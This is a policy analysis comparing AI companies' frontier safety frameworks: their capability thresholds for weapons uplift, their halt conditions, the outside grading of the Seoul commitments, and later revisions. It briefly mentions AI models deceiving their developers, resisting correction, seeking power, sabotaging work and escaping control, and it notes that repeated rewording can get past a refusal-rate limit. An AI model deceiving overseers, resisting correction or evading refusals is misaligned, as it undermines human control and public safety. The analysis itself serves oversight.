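All seven companies described a model that helps someone make a weapon, so their thresholds are fairly easy to compare. Most of them covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons in the same sentence. The table uses the "high" level for OpenAI and Microsoft, at which they would refuse to deploy a model, and the "critical" level for Meta, at which it would stop development.

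| Company | Who gets the help | What the help makes possible | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic science or engineering background | Obtaining, producing or deploying a weapon | Online resources of 2023 |
| OpenAI | Anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course; or an expert | A weapon; for the expert, a novel one | No baseline in the definition |
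| Google | An actor with few resources | A much greater ability to cause mass casualties | Not using generative AI |
| Meta | From small low-skilled groups to well-resourced experts | Essential steps towards known or novel weapons | What could happen without this particular model |
| Microsoft | Someone with moderate skills; or an expert | A known weapon; for the expert, a novel one | Tools and information now available, including open-weight models |
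| Amazon | A non-expert | Reliably producing and deploying a weapon | Public research and tools |
| G42 | Someone with only introductory biology | A biological weapon; separately, the design of far more damaging ones | No baseline in the definition |

Of these thresholds, Anthropic's is the easiest for an outsider to test with an experiment. The company assumed that the attackers would have money and up to a year, but no expertise at the start. A tester could recruit novices, give half of them the model and the other half only what was online in 2023, and compare their progress on harmless stand-in tasks. But the tester would not know how large a difference counts as "significantly" assisting them. If 30% of the first group succeeded and 20% of the second, readers could reasonably disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

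The other definitions in the table have the same problem. OpenAI wrote of "meaningfully improved assistance", Microsoft of "meaningful uplift" and Amazon of "material uplift", where uplift means the extra ability a person gains from the model. None of these definitions includes a number. G42 described its test subject as clearly as Anthropic did, but gave no time limit or baseline, so two testers could design quite different experiments.

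Amazon set a high threshold with the words "reliably produce and deploy". Nobody can lawfully test this in full, so testers would have to infer the answer from safer intermediate steps. A model that helped a novice succeed one time in ten would be alarming, but it might not count as reliable.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) addresses the uncertainty with "early warning evaluations". Google said it would set an alert score below the real threshold so that it would notice when a model was getting close. This is sensible, but the framework gives no scores, so outsiders can't tell where the alert or the threshold is. Google also admitted that it was unclear to what extent reaching a threshold "might translate to harm in real-world contexts".

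The baseline in the last column of the table affects how much risk a framework allows. Anthropic and Google compared their models with a fixed point in the past or with having no generative AI at all. Microsoft and Amazon compared theirs with whatever was already available. A decent argument for the second approach is that withholding a model achieves little if an attacker can download an equally helpful one. But the threshold then rises each time anyone releases something better. Ten successive models could each add a little to what was already public without crossing the threshold, even though the tenth might be far more dangerous than anything that existed before the first.

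Meta went furthest in this direction. In AGORA's copy of its framework, a model is critical only if it would "uniquely enable" an attack scenario, which Meta defined to mean that the scenario would not occur without that model. If a competitor had already released a model with the same ability, Meta could conclude that its own model was not unique, and the competitor could conclude the same about its model by pointing to Meta's.

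However a threshold is worded, outsiders would also struggle to test a model against it. Companies that take these tests seriously first remove the model's refusals, since a thief or a skilled user might get around them. Anthropic said it would test versions without safety training for this reason. The public can use only the version that refuses, so outsiders depend on what the company reports. In late February 2025, OpenAI reported that its deep research system, before mitigations, was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. This told readers how close OpenAI thought it was to its own threshold, which paragraph II asks companies to monitor, but readers could not check that judgment.

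Methods for deciding when a model had crossed such a threshold were still immature after the Paris summit. In May 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' trade body, published *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, which it called "initial guidance" on the question.

### Test scores at xAI and Magic

xAI and Magic relied much more on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks that give a model a score. A score looks like the answer to the problem of vague words, since anyone with the model and the test can repeat the measurement.

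xAI's draft had six such tests for dangerous knowledge. For one on practical virology the example limit was 15%. Beside this xAI put two reference scores: 22.1% for expert virologists answering questions in their own fields, and 35.4% for the best language models of January 2025. The example limits on a general biosecurity test and on two hacking tests were also lower than scores that existing models had already achieved. So on four of the six tests xAI's example would have ruled out a model as capable as those already in use, if that model answered freely.

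That condition explains the low figures. xAI used the scores to check its safeguards, and a model trained to refuse dangerous questions would score badly however much it knew. The draft was unusual in proposing to limit the risk that remained after mitigation, which most capability thresholds leave open. But refusing a list of exam questions doesn't show that a model would resist a determined attacker who asks in a cleverer way. xAI also left itself room to release a model that exceeded the limit, adding that the expected benefits of a release might outweigh the risks on a particular benchmark.

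These thresholds were unfinished in February, so outsiders could not check them. They could have checked a finished version better than any of the seven in the table.

Magic used benchmark scores to set a deadline for building proper tests for dangerous abilities. If its models passed certain scores before those tests were ready, it would stop developing the models until they were. An outsider with access to the model and the benchmark could tell whether a model had passed those scores.

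Magic described its danger thresholds in words, but with more numbers than most companies used. Its cyberattack threshold included a model that cut an expert's cost of finding new software flaws, or of breaking critical infrastructure, at least tenfold. Another version described an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing and has "a substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. Magic called these levels illustrative. A tester could design an experiment around the time and budget, but would have to guess what counts as a substantial chance.

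### Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA

Cohere's framework focuses on its business customers. The harms it covers, such as malware and insecure code, depend heavily on where a business installs the model and how it uses it, so Cohere had a reason not to set one limit for all uses. METR found no capability threshold or halt condition in the framework, so an outsider who discovered that a Cohere model writes insecure code could not say that it had crossed a limit.

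NVIDIA took a related approach, sorting models into risk categories by their abilities, their intended use and how independently they act. METR doesn't count this as a capability threshold. Unlike Cohere, NVIDIA named catastrophic dangers, including cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

Naver is harder to classify because its framework does cover catastrophic risks. Naver wrote that it should deploy AI systems only if its safeguards "have proven effective in mitigating risks", which is a fairly strict rule on its face. But it described no specific capability that would mark a model as potentially dangerous, so outsiders could judge only whether the company seemed satisfied with its safeguards.

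### Outcomes a company will not accept

On the middle reading, a company has to name the outcome it is trying to prevent and treat it as unacceptable. Many capability thresholds mention an outcome in passing, such as a weapon or a mass-casualty event. If that were enough, the middle reading would be the same as the loosest one, so the fair test is whether the company based its threshold on the outcome.

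Meta defined a level of intolerable risk by listing catastrophic outcomes, working back to the steps an attacker would need, and assessing whether a model would make those steps possible. The list included the spread of known chemical and biological weapons to people with little skill, a fully automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network, and widespread economic damage from automated scams. If Meta could not mitigate the risk from a model that uniquely enabled one of these outcomes, it would stop developing the model.

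One step in Meta's process weakens this commitment. After a model reached the critical level, the company would look for other barriers that could stop an attacker from causing the catastrophe. If it found one, it would add a new scenario to the framework and test the model again, and the model could drop to "high". Meta's reasoning is partly sound, because someone who can grow a pathogen but can't spread it has not caused a catastrophe. But the company would be changing its threshold after a model had reached it, while under commercial pressure to find a barrier. A model that dropped to "high" would still face a serious restriction, since Meta promised not to release models at that level either.

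The other framework that might count is xAI's draft, which focuses on attacks that would kill more than a hundred people or do over $1 billion in damage. But xAI said only that it aimed to reduce the risk of such harm, and did not call that risk intolerable.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and G42 could reasonably object that this test is unfair. The closing note of the Seoul commitments allows a company to define its thresholds by the safeguards in place, and all four had described a standard of protection, or a rating after mitigation, that a model must meet. This reading is probably closer to what the signatories thought they were promising, and accepting it would raise the count from one to five of the original sixteen. However, the public would still have no statement of which harms the companies regard as unacceptable.

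### Severity and probability

On the strictest reading, no framework defined a level of intolerable risk. xAI came closest by specifying the harm as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but it described the probability only as "foreseeable and non-trivial". It later set a limit of answering one in 20 restricted queries, which can't be converted into a probability of an attack because nobody knows how many such answers an attack would take.

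California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI that METR quotes, also quantifies the severity of a catastrophic risk but not its likelihood. It sets the severity at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and describes the likelihood only as "foreseeable and material".

The third version of Google's framework, which METR used in December, moved slightly towards this kind of threshold. Its biological-weapons level now depends on "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is severity multiplied by probability, but Google gave no figures. Stelling and colleagues scored every company below 25% for defining its risk tolerance, partly because the companies used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms.

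None of the frameworks put a number on intolerable risk, so no signatory had told the public how much risk it was prepared to impose. That alone doesn't break the promise, because paragraph II doesn't require a number.

### Who promised to stop

Under paragraph IV, a company that can't keep risk below its threshold must stop both deployment and development. In December 2025, METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks included a condition for halting deployment and eight included one for halting development. The March figures, which better reflect the situation at the February deadline, were eight and seven.

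| Company | Deployment, March 2025 | Development, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Withdraws the model if temporary measures are not enough | Pauses training until security is good enough |
| OpenAI | Stops above "medium" after mitigation | Stops above "high" after mitigation, except for safety work |
| Google | "May" put it on hold | "May" put it on hold |
| Meta | No release at "high" | Stops at "critical" |
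| Microsoft | Pauses if it can't sufficiently mitigate a risk | Pauses on the same condition |
| G42 | Restricts deployment if safeguards fall short | Pauses if security falls short |
| Amazon | Does not deploy without adequate safeguards | No condition |
| Naver | Should not deploy without effective safeguards | No condition |
| Magic | No condition | Pauses "in the worst case" |
| xAI, Cohere, NVIDIA | No condition | No condition |

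Six companies, all from the original sixteen, had both a deployment condition and a development condition in March, and the same six had both in December. METR's total for each condition rose by one because xAI gained a deployment condition and NVIDIA gained a development condition, but neither company had both.

These additions are also rather weak. METR credits xAI with a provision for halting because the company set limits for deployment. One is the limit on restricted answers. Another only requires a model to lie less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. For NVIDIA, METR quotes "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", which doesn't specify when a pause would be necessary. It is unclear whether NVIDIA had changed its text since March or METR had read the old one more generously.

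Some of the six were firmer than others. Microsoft made the plainest promise, to pause development and deployment until mitigation "practices evolve to meet the risk". Anthropic gave the most specific sequence of steps, from temporary measures such as blocking some of the model's answers to deleting its weights. Google promised much less. It wrote that its response "may involve" putting work on hold, and that its adoption of the protocols as a whole might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Its reason was that one careful company can't protect society if the others release equally dangerous models, but the Seoul commitments contain no such condition. Because Google didn't firmly promise to stop, a strict reader would count five companies with both halts, or four if G42's promise to "restrict" deployment is too loose.

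METR's ticks also don't show a change at OpenAI. The version in force at the deadline barred OpenAI from deploying any model rated above "medium" after mitigation. The version METR used in December requires the company to have "sufficiently minimized" the risks of severe harm and gives its leadership the final decision, "including accepting any residual risks". Both versions get a tick for halting deployment, but an outsider could have caught OpenAI breaking the first rule much more easily than the second.

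### Reasons and government input

Under Paragraph II, companies should also explain how they arrived at their thresholds, with examples and with input from trusted actors such as their home governments. Meta did this most fully. It listed four criteria for including an outcome: the outcome must have a plausible path, be catastrophic, not already be possible with existing tools, and have effects that are immediate or beyond remedy. It then described one or two scenarios for each outcome, though it withheld the detailed steps for security reasons. It also said its analysis drew on "engagements with governments", without naming any.

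Google explained in a sentence or two that it identifies the main paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then works out the smallest set of abilities a model would need to follow them. It gave a reason for the level of security it recommended at each misuse threshold. In its acknowledgements, it thanked METR, several other outside groups and the UK AI Safety Institute, which is a government body but not part of Google's home government.

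Microsoft said that internal and external experts advised on its list of dangerous abilities, and that it chose those it thought could emerge in the short to medium term. G42 credited METR and SaferAI, which are not governments but clearly count as trusted actors. xAI gave reference scores but did not explain why it chose 15% rather than, say, 10% or 25%, and it mentioned no government role in setting the limits. Companies agreed in Seoul to include government input only "as appropriate", so they could leave it out without clearly breaking their word, but xAI's failure to explain its choice of 15% is harder to excuse.

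### The companies' case for words over numbers

Microsoft defended its qualitative thresholds in a single sentence, writing that they offer "important flexibility across different models and contexts" while the understanding of how to assess frontier AI is still young. If a company had set its limit in 2023 as a score on a biology test, by 2025 the test might have been out of date, or its answers might have leaked into the training data. The company would then have had to keep a limit that no longer measured the danger or abandon it publicly. If it had defined the limit as a written description of the danger, it could have changed the test and kept the limit.

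Meta said in a footnote that the science of evaluation was not yet good enough to give "definitive quantitative metrics for uplift". It left the judgment to experts and senior managers instead.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) makes this case most fully. Like Koessler and colleagues, the forum sees the appeal of limits stated directly as risk but finds them hard to apply. Aviation regulators can use such limits, for example a maximum chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, because they have decades of accidents to learn from and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have almost no record of catastrophes, may face kinds of failure nobody has seen, and would have to predict how millions of people will use a general-purpose tool. The forum adds that companies shouldn't decide alone how much risk the public must bear. It considers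 capability thresholds a workable compromise because they are more closely tied to danger than the amount of computing used in training and easier to measure than risk itself.

Much of this is persuasive. A company that announced a one-in-a-million chance of disaster in February 2025 would have been guessing, and the false precision might have reassured people who should have stayed worried. The argument about public choice is less persuasive, because a company that releases a model has already made that choice for the public.

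Flexibility also has a drawback that Microsoft's sentence omits. If "meaningful uplift" can mean different things for different models, the company can decide what it means after seeing the results, when it has a finished product to sell. The forum warns that without thresholds fixed in advance, decisions about safety "may become more ad hoc". A threshold that is fixed in advance but loosely worded only partly prevents this.

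The companies could have set numerical thresholds without estimating the probability of a global catastrophe. Elsewhere in its framework, Microsoft said it would check any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations early for dangerous abilities, and repeat its checks at least every six months. It could have used figures for its weapons threshold too, for example by publishing how much better novices had to perform in a trial before it would call the uplift meaningful, and openly revising that figure as the tests improved.

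## The first outside grades, February 2025

The French organisers of the Paris summit left the Seoul promise off the official programme, and no government seems to have published a review of whether the companies kept it. The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, published the first grades in an online report card on the day the summit opened. The group found that ten of the original sixteen companies had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Six companies got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-.

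### What happened in Paris

Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet wrote in *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* (2025) that the summit programme "excluded follow-up" from the companies that had promised frameworks. RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, published the piece, and both authors worked at SaferAI, the non-profit that had helped G42 with its framework. They wanted governments to take such frameworks seriously, so they were not neutral about the programme. Their description still seems right, because other observers described it in much the same way.

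Companies did present their frameworks in Paris that week, but in hotels away from the summit site. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI governance, wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025) that participating organisations had "hastily organised" these presentations. He lists giving companies a venue to present and improve their frameworks among the original aims of the summit series. *France's AI Action Summit*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, also says that frontier risks were discussed at side events. Companies could therefore discuss their frameworks with researchers without having to answer for them before the assembled governments.

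France had other aims for the event, which it renamed the AI Action Summit and widened to about a hundred countries. President Macron used it to announce €109 billion of private investment in French AI. The Seoul text also did not require the next host to check on the companies.

The AI policy newsletter Transformer was more critical. Its article *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* says the summit was supposed to build on the Seoul promises and "ignored them entirely". It also complains of endless promotion of Mistral AI, whose co-founders include Cédric O, a former French digital minister. Mistral had published no framework, so an official session on whether companies had kept their promises would have embarrassed the host country's best-known AI company. That may have made the organisers reluctant to hold one, though there is no evidence that it explains the programme.

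The United States, home to nine of the original sixteen companies, was no keener. "I am not here to talk about AI safety," Vice-President JD Vance told the summit. Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, argued in Deccan Herald's *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough* that governments should have gone well beyond a review and turned the voluntary commitments into requirements to test new systems before release and share the results.

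Britain refused to sign the summit's closing statement, partly because it found too little practical clarity there on global governance, but it published no assessment of whether companies had kept their Seoul commitments. The UK government's web page for the commitments shows one update since May 2024, which added the late joiners on 7 February 2025. No review by the South Korean or French government has come to light either, though officials in all three countries may have checked in private.

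### How the Seoul Commitment Tracker worked

The Midas Project, then about a year old and staffed mostly by unpaid volunteers, graded the companies on their Seoul commitments, which the governments had not done. The group investigates AI companies and campaigns against corner-cutting, so its grades are likely to be strict. Its executive director, Tyler Johnston, announced the Seoul Commitment Tracker on the online forum LessWrong on 10 February. The tracker covered the sixteen original signatories but not the four that joined later.

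Johnston said the grades reflected the quality of each company's written commitments and, where there was evidence, how well the company had carried them out. Most companies' frameworks were only days old, so there can't have been much evidence of how they were carried out, and the grades mostly reflect what the companies wrote. Johnston planned to update the grades as companies published or revised their policies.

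The Midas Project says the tracker assessed "five key components" of the promise, but neither its short description of the tracker nor its press release of 19 February lists them. The Seoul text has eight numbered paragraphs, so the group must have merged some or left some out. The release also gives no weights, so a reader can't tell from it whether, for example, a missing halt condition would lower a company's mark by one grade or three.

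### The grades

The Midas Project gave only one company's letter grade in the press release, Anthropic's B-. It said no company did better, six got an F, and ten fell short, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI.

These figures and the publication record show roughly where the other companies stood. According to ITU's summary of the tracker, six companies fully met the commitments, four partly met them and six fell short. The six that fell short are probably the six with an F, and probably also the six without a framework for severe risks (Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai, IBM and Samsung), since these are unlikely to have scored above a company that had published one. If so, the four partial results belong to companies that published a framework or a draft, including Meta and xAI.

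In the table, everything marked "probably" is an inference of this kind.

| Company | Published by 19 February 2025 | Fulfilled every component? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Finished framework | Probably | B- |
| Amazon, Cohere, Google, G42, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI | Finished frameworks | Probably five of the seven | B- or lower |
| Meta | Finished framework | No | B- or lower, probably above F |
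| xAI | Draft | No | B- or lower, probably above F |
| IBM, Samsung Electronics | Documents on other subjects | Probably not | Probably F |
| Mistral AI | Nothing | No | Probably F |
| Inflection AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai | Nothing | Probably not | Probably F |

Two more companies must have published a framework and still fallen short. Cohere and Naver are the most likely, because neither had set a capability threshold. Amazon and Google are also possible, because Amazon had no condition for halting development and Google had promised only that it "may" put work on hold.

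No company got higher than a B-, including the six that fully met the commitments. The Midas Project seems to have judged whether a company had addressed each component at all, and separately how well it had done so. Quoting only ITU's figure of six makes those companies look better than the group thought they were.

The group did praise OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others for addressing biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that act on their own, and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing different ones. The praise is fair, though discussing these risks is easier than setting limits on them.

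### Meta and xAI

xAI's result is easy to explain, because its draft set no actual limits. The Midas Project can only have graded the first draft, because xAI's second is dated the day after the press release. The group later pointed out that xAI had missed its own deadline for finishing the document.

Meta's failing grade is much harder to understand, because Meta had explained its thresholds more fully than any other company and had promised both halts. If The Midas Project had looked only at thresholds and halt conditions, Meta should have passed. The group must have found fault with something else, or read Meta's promises more sceptically than METR did. It didn't name the component that Meta missed in its press release.

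A grader could reasonably mark Meta down for terms such as its "uniquely enable" test and its freedom to lower a model's risk level after the model had reached the critical level. Johnston had also complained publicly about a clause on the cost of security. These terms made Meta's promise weaker than it looked, but they aren't evidence that Meta failed to publish what it had promised. The grader has to decide how much that weakness should matter.

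### Which verdicts depend on the marker

The verdicts on Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai require almost no judgement, because nobody could find a published framework from any of them, and a link to one would have disproved the verdict. Nine months later, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) still counted eight of the twenty signatories without a framework, including all three Chinese companies. That total treats IBM and Samsung as not having one.

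The verdicts on IBM and Samsung take slightly more judgement, because a grader first has to decide that their documents don't count. But even a grader who credited them with publishing on time could hardly have passed them on every component.

The group called every company's thresholds "vague and non-comprehensive," which doesn't help a reader tell the companies apart. Comprehensiveness is largely checkable, and most companies, for instance, had no threshold for models that might escape human control. Vagueness is more a matter of degree. Anthropic's biological-weapons threshold is far easier to test against than Microsoft's, though neither includes a number.

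The tracker's list of companies that had published nothing is solid evidence, but its letter grades are almost entirely Johnston's informed judgement. When he announced them, he wrote "Don't take the grades too seriously," called the tracker "one opinionated take" and asked readers to point out anything it had missed. The press release nine days later and ITU's summary both omit this warning and present the results with much more confidence.

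Johnston concluded more broadly that compliance and quality were both "much worse than I would have hoped". Supporters of safety frameworks had hoped that companies would compete to have the strictest one, to attract staff and earn public trust, and that regulators could later adopt whatever worked best. Johnston saw little sign of urgency, and thought the policies differed mainly in "how vague they can be while claiming to manage risks".

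That last remark goes too far, because the frameworks also differed in substance, such as in how companies chose their thresholds and whether they promised to halt development. Regulators could learn from these differences. Johnston's point about competition is more convincing. A company that wanted to outdo its rivals on safety would probably not have waited until the week of the deadline to publish.

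### Can a promise with an escape clause count?

A few days before he announced the tracker, Johnston criticised a sentence in Meta's framework and a paragraph in Google's. He thought each let the company drop its safeguards when they became inconvenient, and he doubted that policies with such clauses "really count as fulfilling a commitment".

In its sentence on security, Meta said it would restrict access to a small number of experts and protect the model from hacking and theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Johnston took this to mean that Meta would protect the model if doing so suited Meta, which is how a company decides everything anyway. He wrote that with a disclaimer like that, Meta might as well promise a million-dollar cheque to anyone who asks.

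He is right about the word "commercially". Security experts can argue about what is technically feasible because they know what protections exist and roughly how well they work, but only Meta knows what it would consider too expensive. Paragraph VII of the Seoul text makes an allowance for commercial interests, but it covers only what a company tells the public, so it doesn't let a company leave out a safeguard because of the cost.

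Still, the clause weakens only Meta's protection against theft of a model that reaches the critical level. It does not qualify Meta's separate promise to stop developing that model. This leaves a gap in the framework, but a smaller one than if Meta had promised to stop only when it could afford to.

Google's paragraph affects much more of its policy. Its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". The Seoul commitments contain no language that lets companies abandon their promises if others are doing worse, as Johnston pointed out sarcastically.

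Conditions are normal in safety frameworks, most of which rest on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "if-then commitments". When the condition is a capability threshold, which concerns how dangerous the model is, testers can at least try to establish whether it has been met. Google's condition is harder to check because it concerns competitors, and the company didn't specify which competitors matter, how similar their protocols must be or who would decide. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether Google was still bound by its own policy.

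Google did have a serious reason for the condition. Some safeguards achieve little unless other developers adopt them too. If five companies have equally capable models and only one blocks requests for help with a biological weapon, an attacker will use one of the other four. The careful company has then paid for filters that prevent almost nothing and may annoy some legitimate biologists.

But this reasoning works much less well for accidents. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each of the five models has an independent 1% chance per year of escaping its developer's control. The chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. If one company makes its own model completely safe, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. That company has removed about a fifth of the danger by itself.

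Google partly recognises this difference. It says that "certain mitigations" lose much of their social value when others don't apply them, but it makes its adoption of the protocols in general depend on the rest of the field. It would have been easier to defend a narrower clause that listed the safeguards that work only if other companies use them too, and kept an unconditional promise on the others, including Google's plans for models that might undermine human control.

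The companies could also appeal to the clause in the Seoul text, which AGORA reproduces, that allows their approaches to evolve. This is a good defence for a company that drops a safeguard after research shows it doesn't work and publicly explains why. It doesn't defend Google's condition well, because a competitor's decision to skip a safeguard is not a scientific finding. It also does little to defend Meta's clause, which would let the company do less because of cost without first revising its framework.

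Stating such conditions openly has some merit. The Seoul commitments are voluntary, so a company with an unconditional policy can break it, and the public might learn only afterwards. Google at least warned its readers in advance. Johnston partly agreed. He thought it was good for companies to state their intentions in public, and that this might help turn the safeguards into formal standards, but he objected to presenting intentions as commitments. Anthropic had described some of its future safeguards as anticipated and non-binding, and if Meta and Google meant theirs in the same way, he wrote, "I wish they'd label it as such".

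## Late, revised and missing frameworks, 2025 to 2026

By December 2026, ten of the original sixteen companies had a finished safety framework, up from nine when the Paris summit closed. xAI finished the tenth in August 2025. The companies that had published nothing by the deadline still seem to have published nothing. The largest developers rewrote their frameworks, some several times, and in the new versions they tend to describe the dangers more precisely but promise less about stopping.

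### xAI's missed deadline

In its draft, xAI gave itself a three-month deadline. That deadline fell on 10 May 2025, or on 20 May if counted from the draft xAI reissued on 20 February, and the company missed both dates.

The Midas Project noticed the lapse, and the news site TechCrunch reported it. The technology blog 512 Pixels reprinted part of that report in *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy*. TechCrunch wrongly wrote that xAI had published its draft "in February at the AI Seoul Summit". The draft came out on the opening day of the Paris summit. The error makes xAI look better, because a draft in Seoul would have been a quick start, but the finished framework was due by Paris.

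The final version is dated 20 August 2025, 102 days after 10 May. xAI did not mention the delay in its introduction.

xAI released a new model, Grok 4, while the framework was overdue. Finishing on time would have mattered for that model, because the draft excluded models already in development. In a disclosure about training data attached to its next framework, xAI (2025) wrote that Grok 4 had begun training around September 2024. By the company's own account, then, the draft never applied to it.

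No other original signatory finished its first framework so late, and NVIDIA, a late joiner, was at most several weeks behind.

### Four versions of xAI's limits

xAI has now published four substantially different texts. The third, dated 30 December 2025, was written to comply with a new California law, and the fourth, of 30 June 2026, uses the terms of a European code of practice.

| | Draft, February 2025 | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
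|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in focus | Over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | The same | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | No figure |
| Scores on tests of dangerous knowledge | Six tests, each with an example limit | Five of the six tests, no limits | The same five, no limits | No tests named |
| Restricted biology and chemistry questions answered | No limit | Fewer than 1 in 20 | Fewer than 1 in 20 | No limit |
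| Lying under pressure | Example limit of 50% | Less than half the time | Less than half the time | No limit |
| Wanting power, resisting correction | Four example limits | Dropped | Dropped | No limit |
| Models covered | Future models only | Current models too | Current models too | Current models too |

By August, xAI had removed the draft's limits on how high a model could score on tests of dangerous knowledge, though it still named most of the tests, including the virology exam and the hacking challenges. It instead set a limit on an internal test it had built with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The new limit is firmer than the draft's examples, but harder to check because outsiders can't repeat the test.

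A model could also meet the limit and still answer a persistent attacker, because the limit applies to the average rate of answering. If a model answers just under 5% of restricted questions and each rewording is an independent attempt, an attacker who tries twenty wordings has about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). The actual chance would differ because real attempts are not independent and xAI also uses filters and monitoring.

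Parts of the August text improved on the February draft. xAI identified five steps on the way to a biological or chemical weapon, such as getting round export controls or acquiring a listed pathogen, and said that it used filters to block help with them. The draft had said only that xAI might "potentially utilize" filters. But where xAI had said in February that it "would immediately notify" law enforcement of an imminent catastrophe, it wrote in August that it "may" do so if it decided that this was warranted.

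In the June 2026 text, xAI (2026) gave no numerical limits. It made its first clear promise about development, which was to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it judged the risks acceptable. That is closer to paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments, on what happens at a threshold, than anything xAI had written before. But xAI judges acceptability by reviewing "risk tiers" that it doesn't describe, so outsiders can't tell when a model has crossed one.

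xAI also changed its mind about cyberattacks. In 2025 it relied on its models' basic training to refuse criminal requests, because outside testers had found them less capable than a human professional. By June 2026 it accepted that frontier models could already give attackers "meaningful uplift" in planning and carrying out attacks. It added filters and monitoring but set no point at which the risk would be too high.

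### Why METR still gives xAI a tick

In December 2025, months after the limits in xAI's draft had disappeared, METR counted xAI among the nine companies with capability thresholds. As evidence, it quoted xAI's statement that it "may utilize" "quantitative thresholds, metrics, and procedures". xAI's August text did contain two numbers, so METR's classification is defensible as a record that xAI had set limits of some kind.

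xAI's framework fits METR's own definition poorly, though, because its two numbers measure how often a model gives a forbidden answer and how often it lies, not what it can do. A model could become much better at designing pathogens without changing either number, as long as it kept refusing.

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a regular review of large AI developers, is harsher. The institute found no procedure connecting a breach of xAI's two numerical thresholds to a decision about deployment, and called the thresholds "effectively non-binding". That goes slightly too far, because xAI calls both of them its criteria for accepting a model's risk at deployment, though it doesn't say what it would do with a model that failed. The institute reviewed the August 2025 version, which xAI had replaced in December, but the thresholds were the same in both.

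METR's tick would be hard to justify for xAI's June 2026 text. xAI may still consider the limits in its December document to be in force, but the two documents have the same title, and the June one appears to replace the December one.

### Clearer dangers, weaker promises to stop

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta all had frameworks by the deadline and have since revised them. The Future of Life Institute concluded in July 2026 that all four had "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally" if a model approached a limit. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

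A revision can improve a framework in one respect and weaken it in another. Stelling and colleagues complain that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will decide or to tell whether it kept its word. It therefore seems fair to judge the new versions by whether they make a company's behaviour easier or harder to predict.

**Anthropic** had the most detailed plan for stopping as of February 2025. METR's *Published company policies* lists seven versions of Anthropic's policy since then, from 2.1 in March 2025 to 3.4. The major change came in version 3.0, in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute calls this change a "walk-back on pause commitments" and wants Anthropic to reverse it.

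According to the institute's account of version 3.2, from April 2026, Anthropic separates what it recommends for the whole industry from what it promises to do itself. It recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing a model. Its own promises are less ambitious. For known chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it will maintain or improve its existing protections. For models that might sabotage human work in high-stakes settings, it will investigate and share more about their abilities and behaviour.

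With this arrangement, Anthropic is honest about the gap between what it thinks is needed and what it is willing to guarantee. But the promise is weaker than the earlier policy, which committed Anthropic to pause training if its security wasn't good enough. A company can maintain existing protections while its models become much more dangerous.

Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months, in which it explains how it decided whether to continue developing and deploying its models. It has also committed to outside audits. Readers will therefore learn more about its decisions than they did in 2025, but mostly after it has made them.

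**OpenAI** replaced its 2023 "beta" framework with Version 2 on 15 April 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's list of framework dates (2025). Version 2 dropped the fixed "medium" ceiling on deployment, so outsiders are less able to predict what OpenAI will release.

OpenAI's thresholds became clearer. It defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That threshold is far higher than the one in California's law, but it is explicit. OpenAI also added a baseline to its threshold for biological and chemical weapons. METR quotes OpenAI as comparing the help a novice gets from the model with the tools available in 2021. Because that date is fixed, the baseline doesn't shift over time as it does in Microsoft's and Amazon's frameworks.

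OpenAI also allowed itself to adjust its safeguards in response to what other developers release, on three conditions. The change must not increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI must publicly acknowledge it, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's. Google's February 2025 clause about other developers had no comparable limits. OpenAI's is the better example for a company that wants such an escape clause, although OpenAI itself judges whether overall risk has increased.

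Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was revising its framework again, after its Astra model came close to the "critical" threshold for cyberattacks. The breach in the headline was a separate incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI cited both events as signs of growing risk and announced stronger monitoring, security and alignment work.

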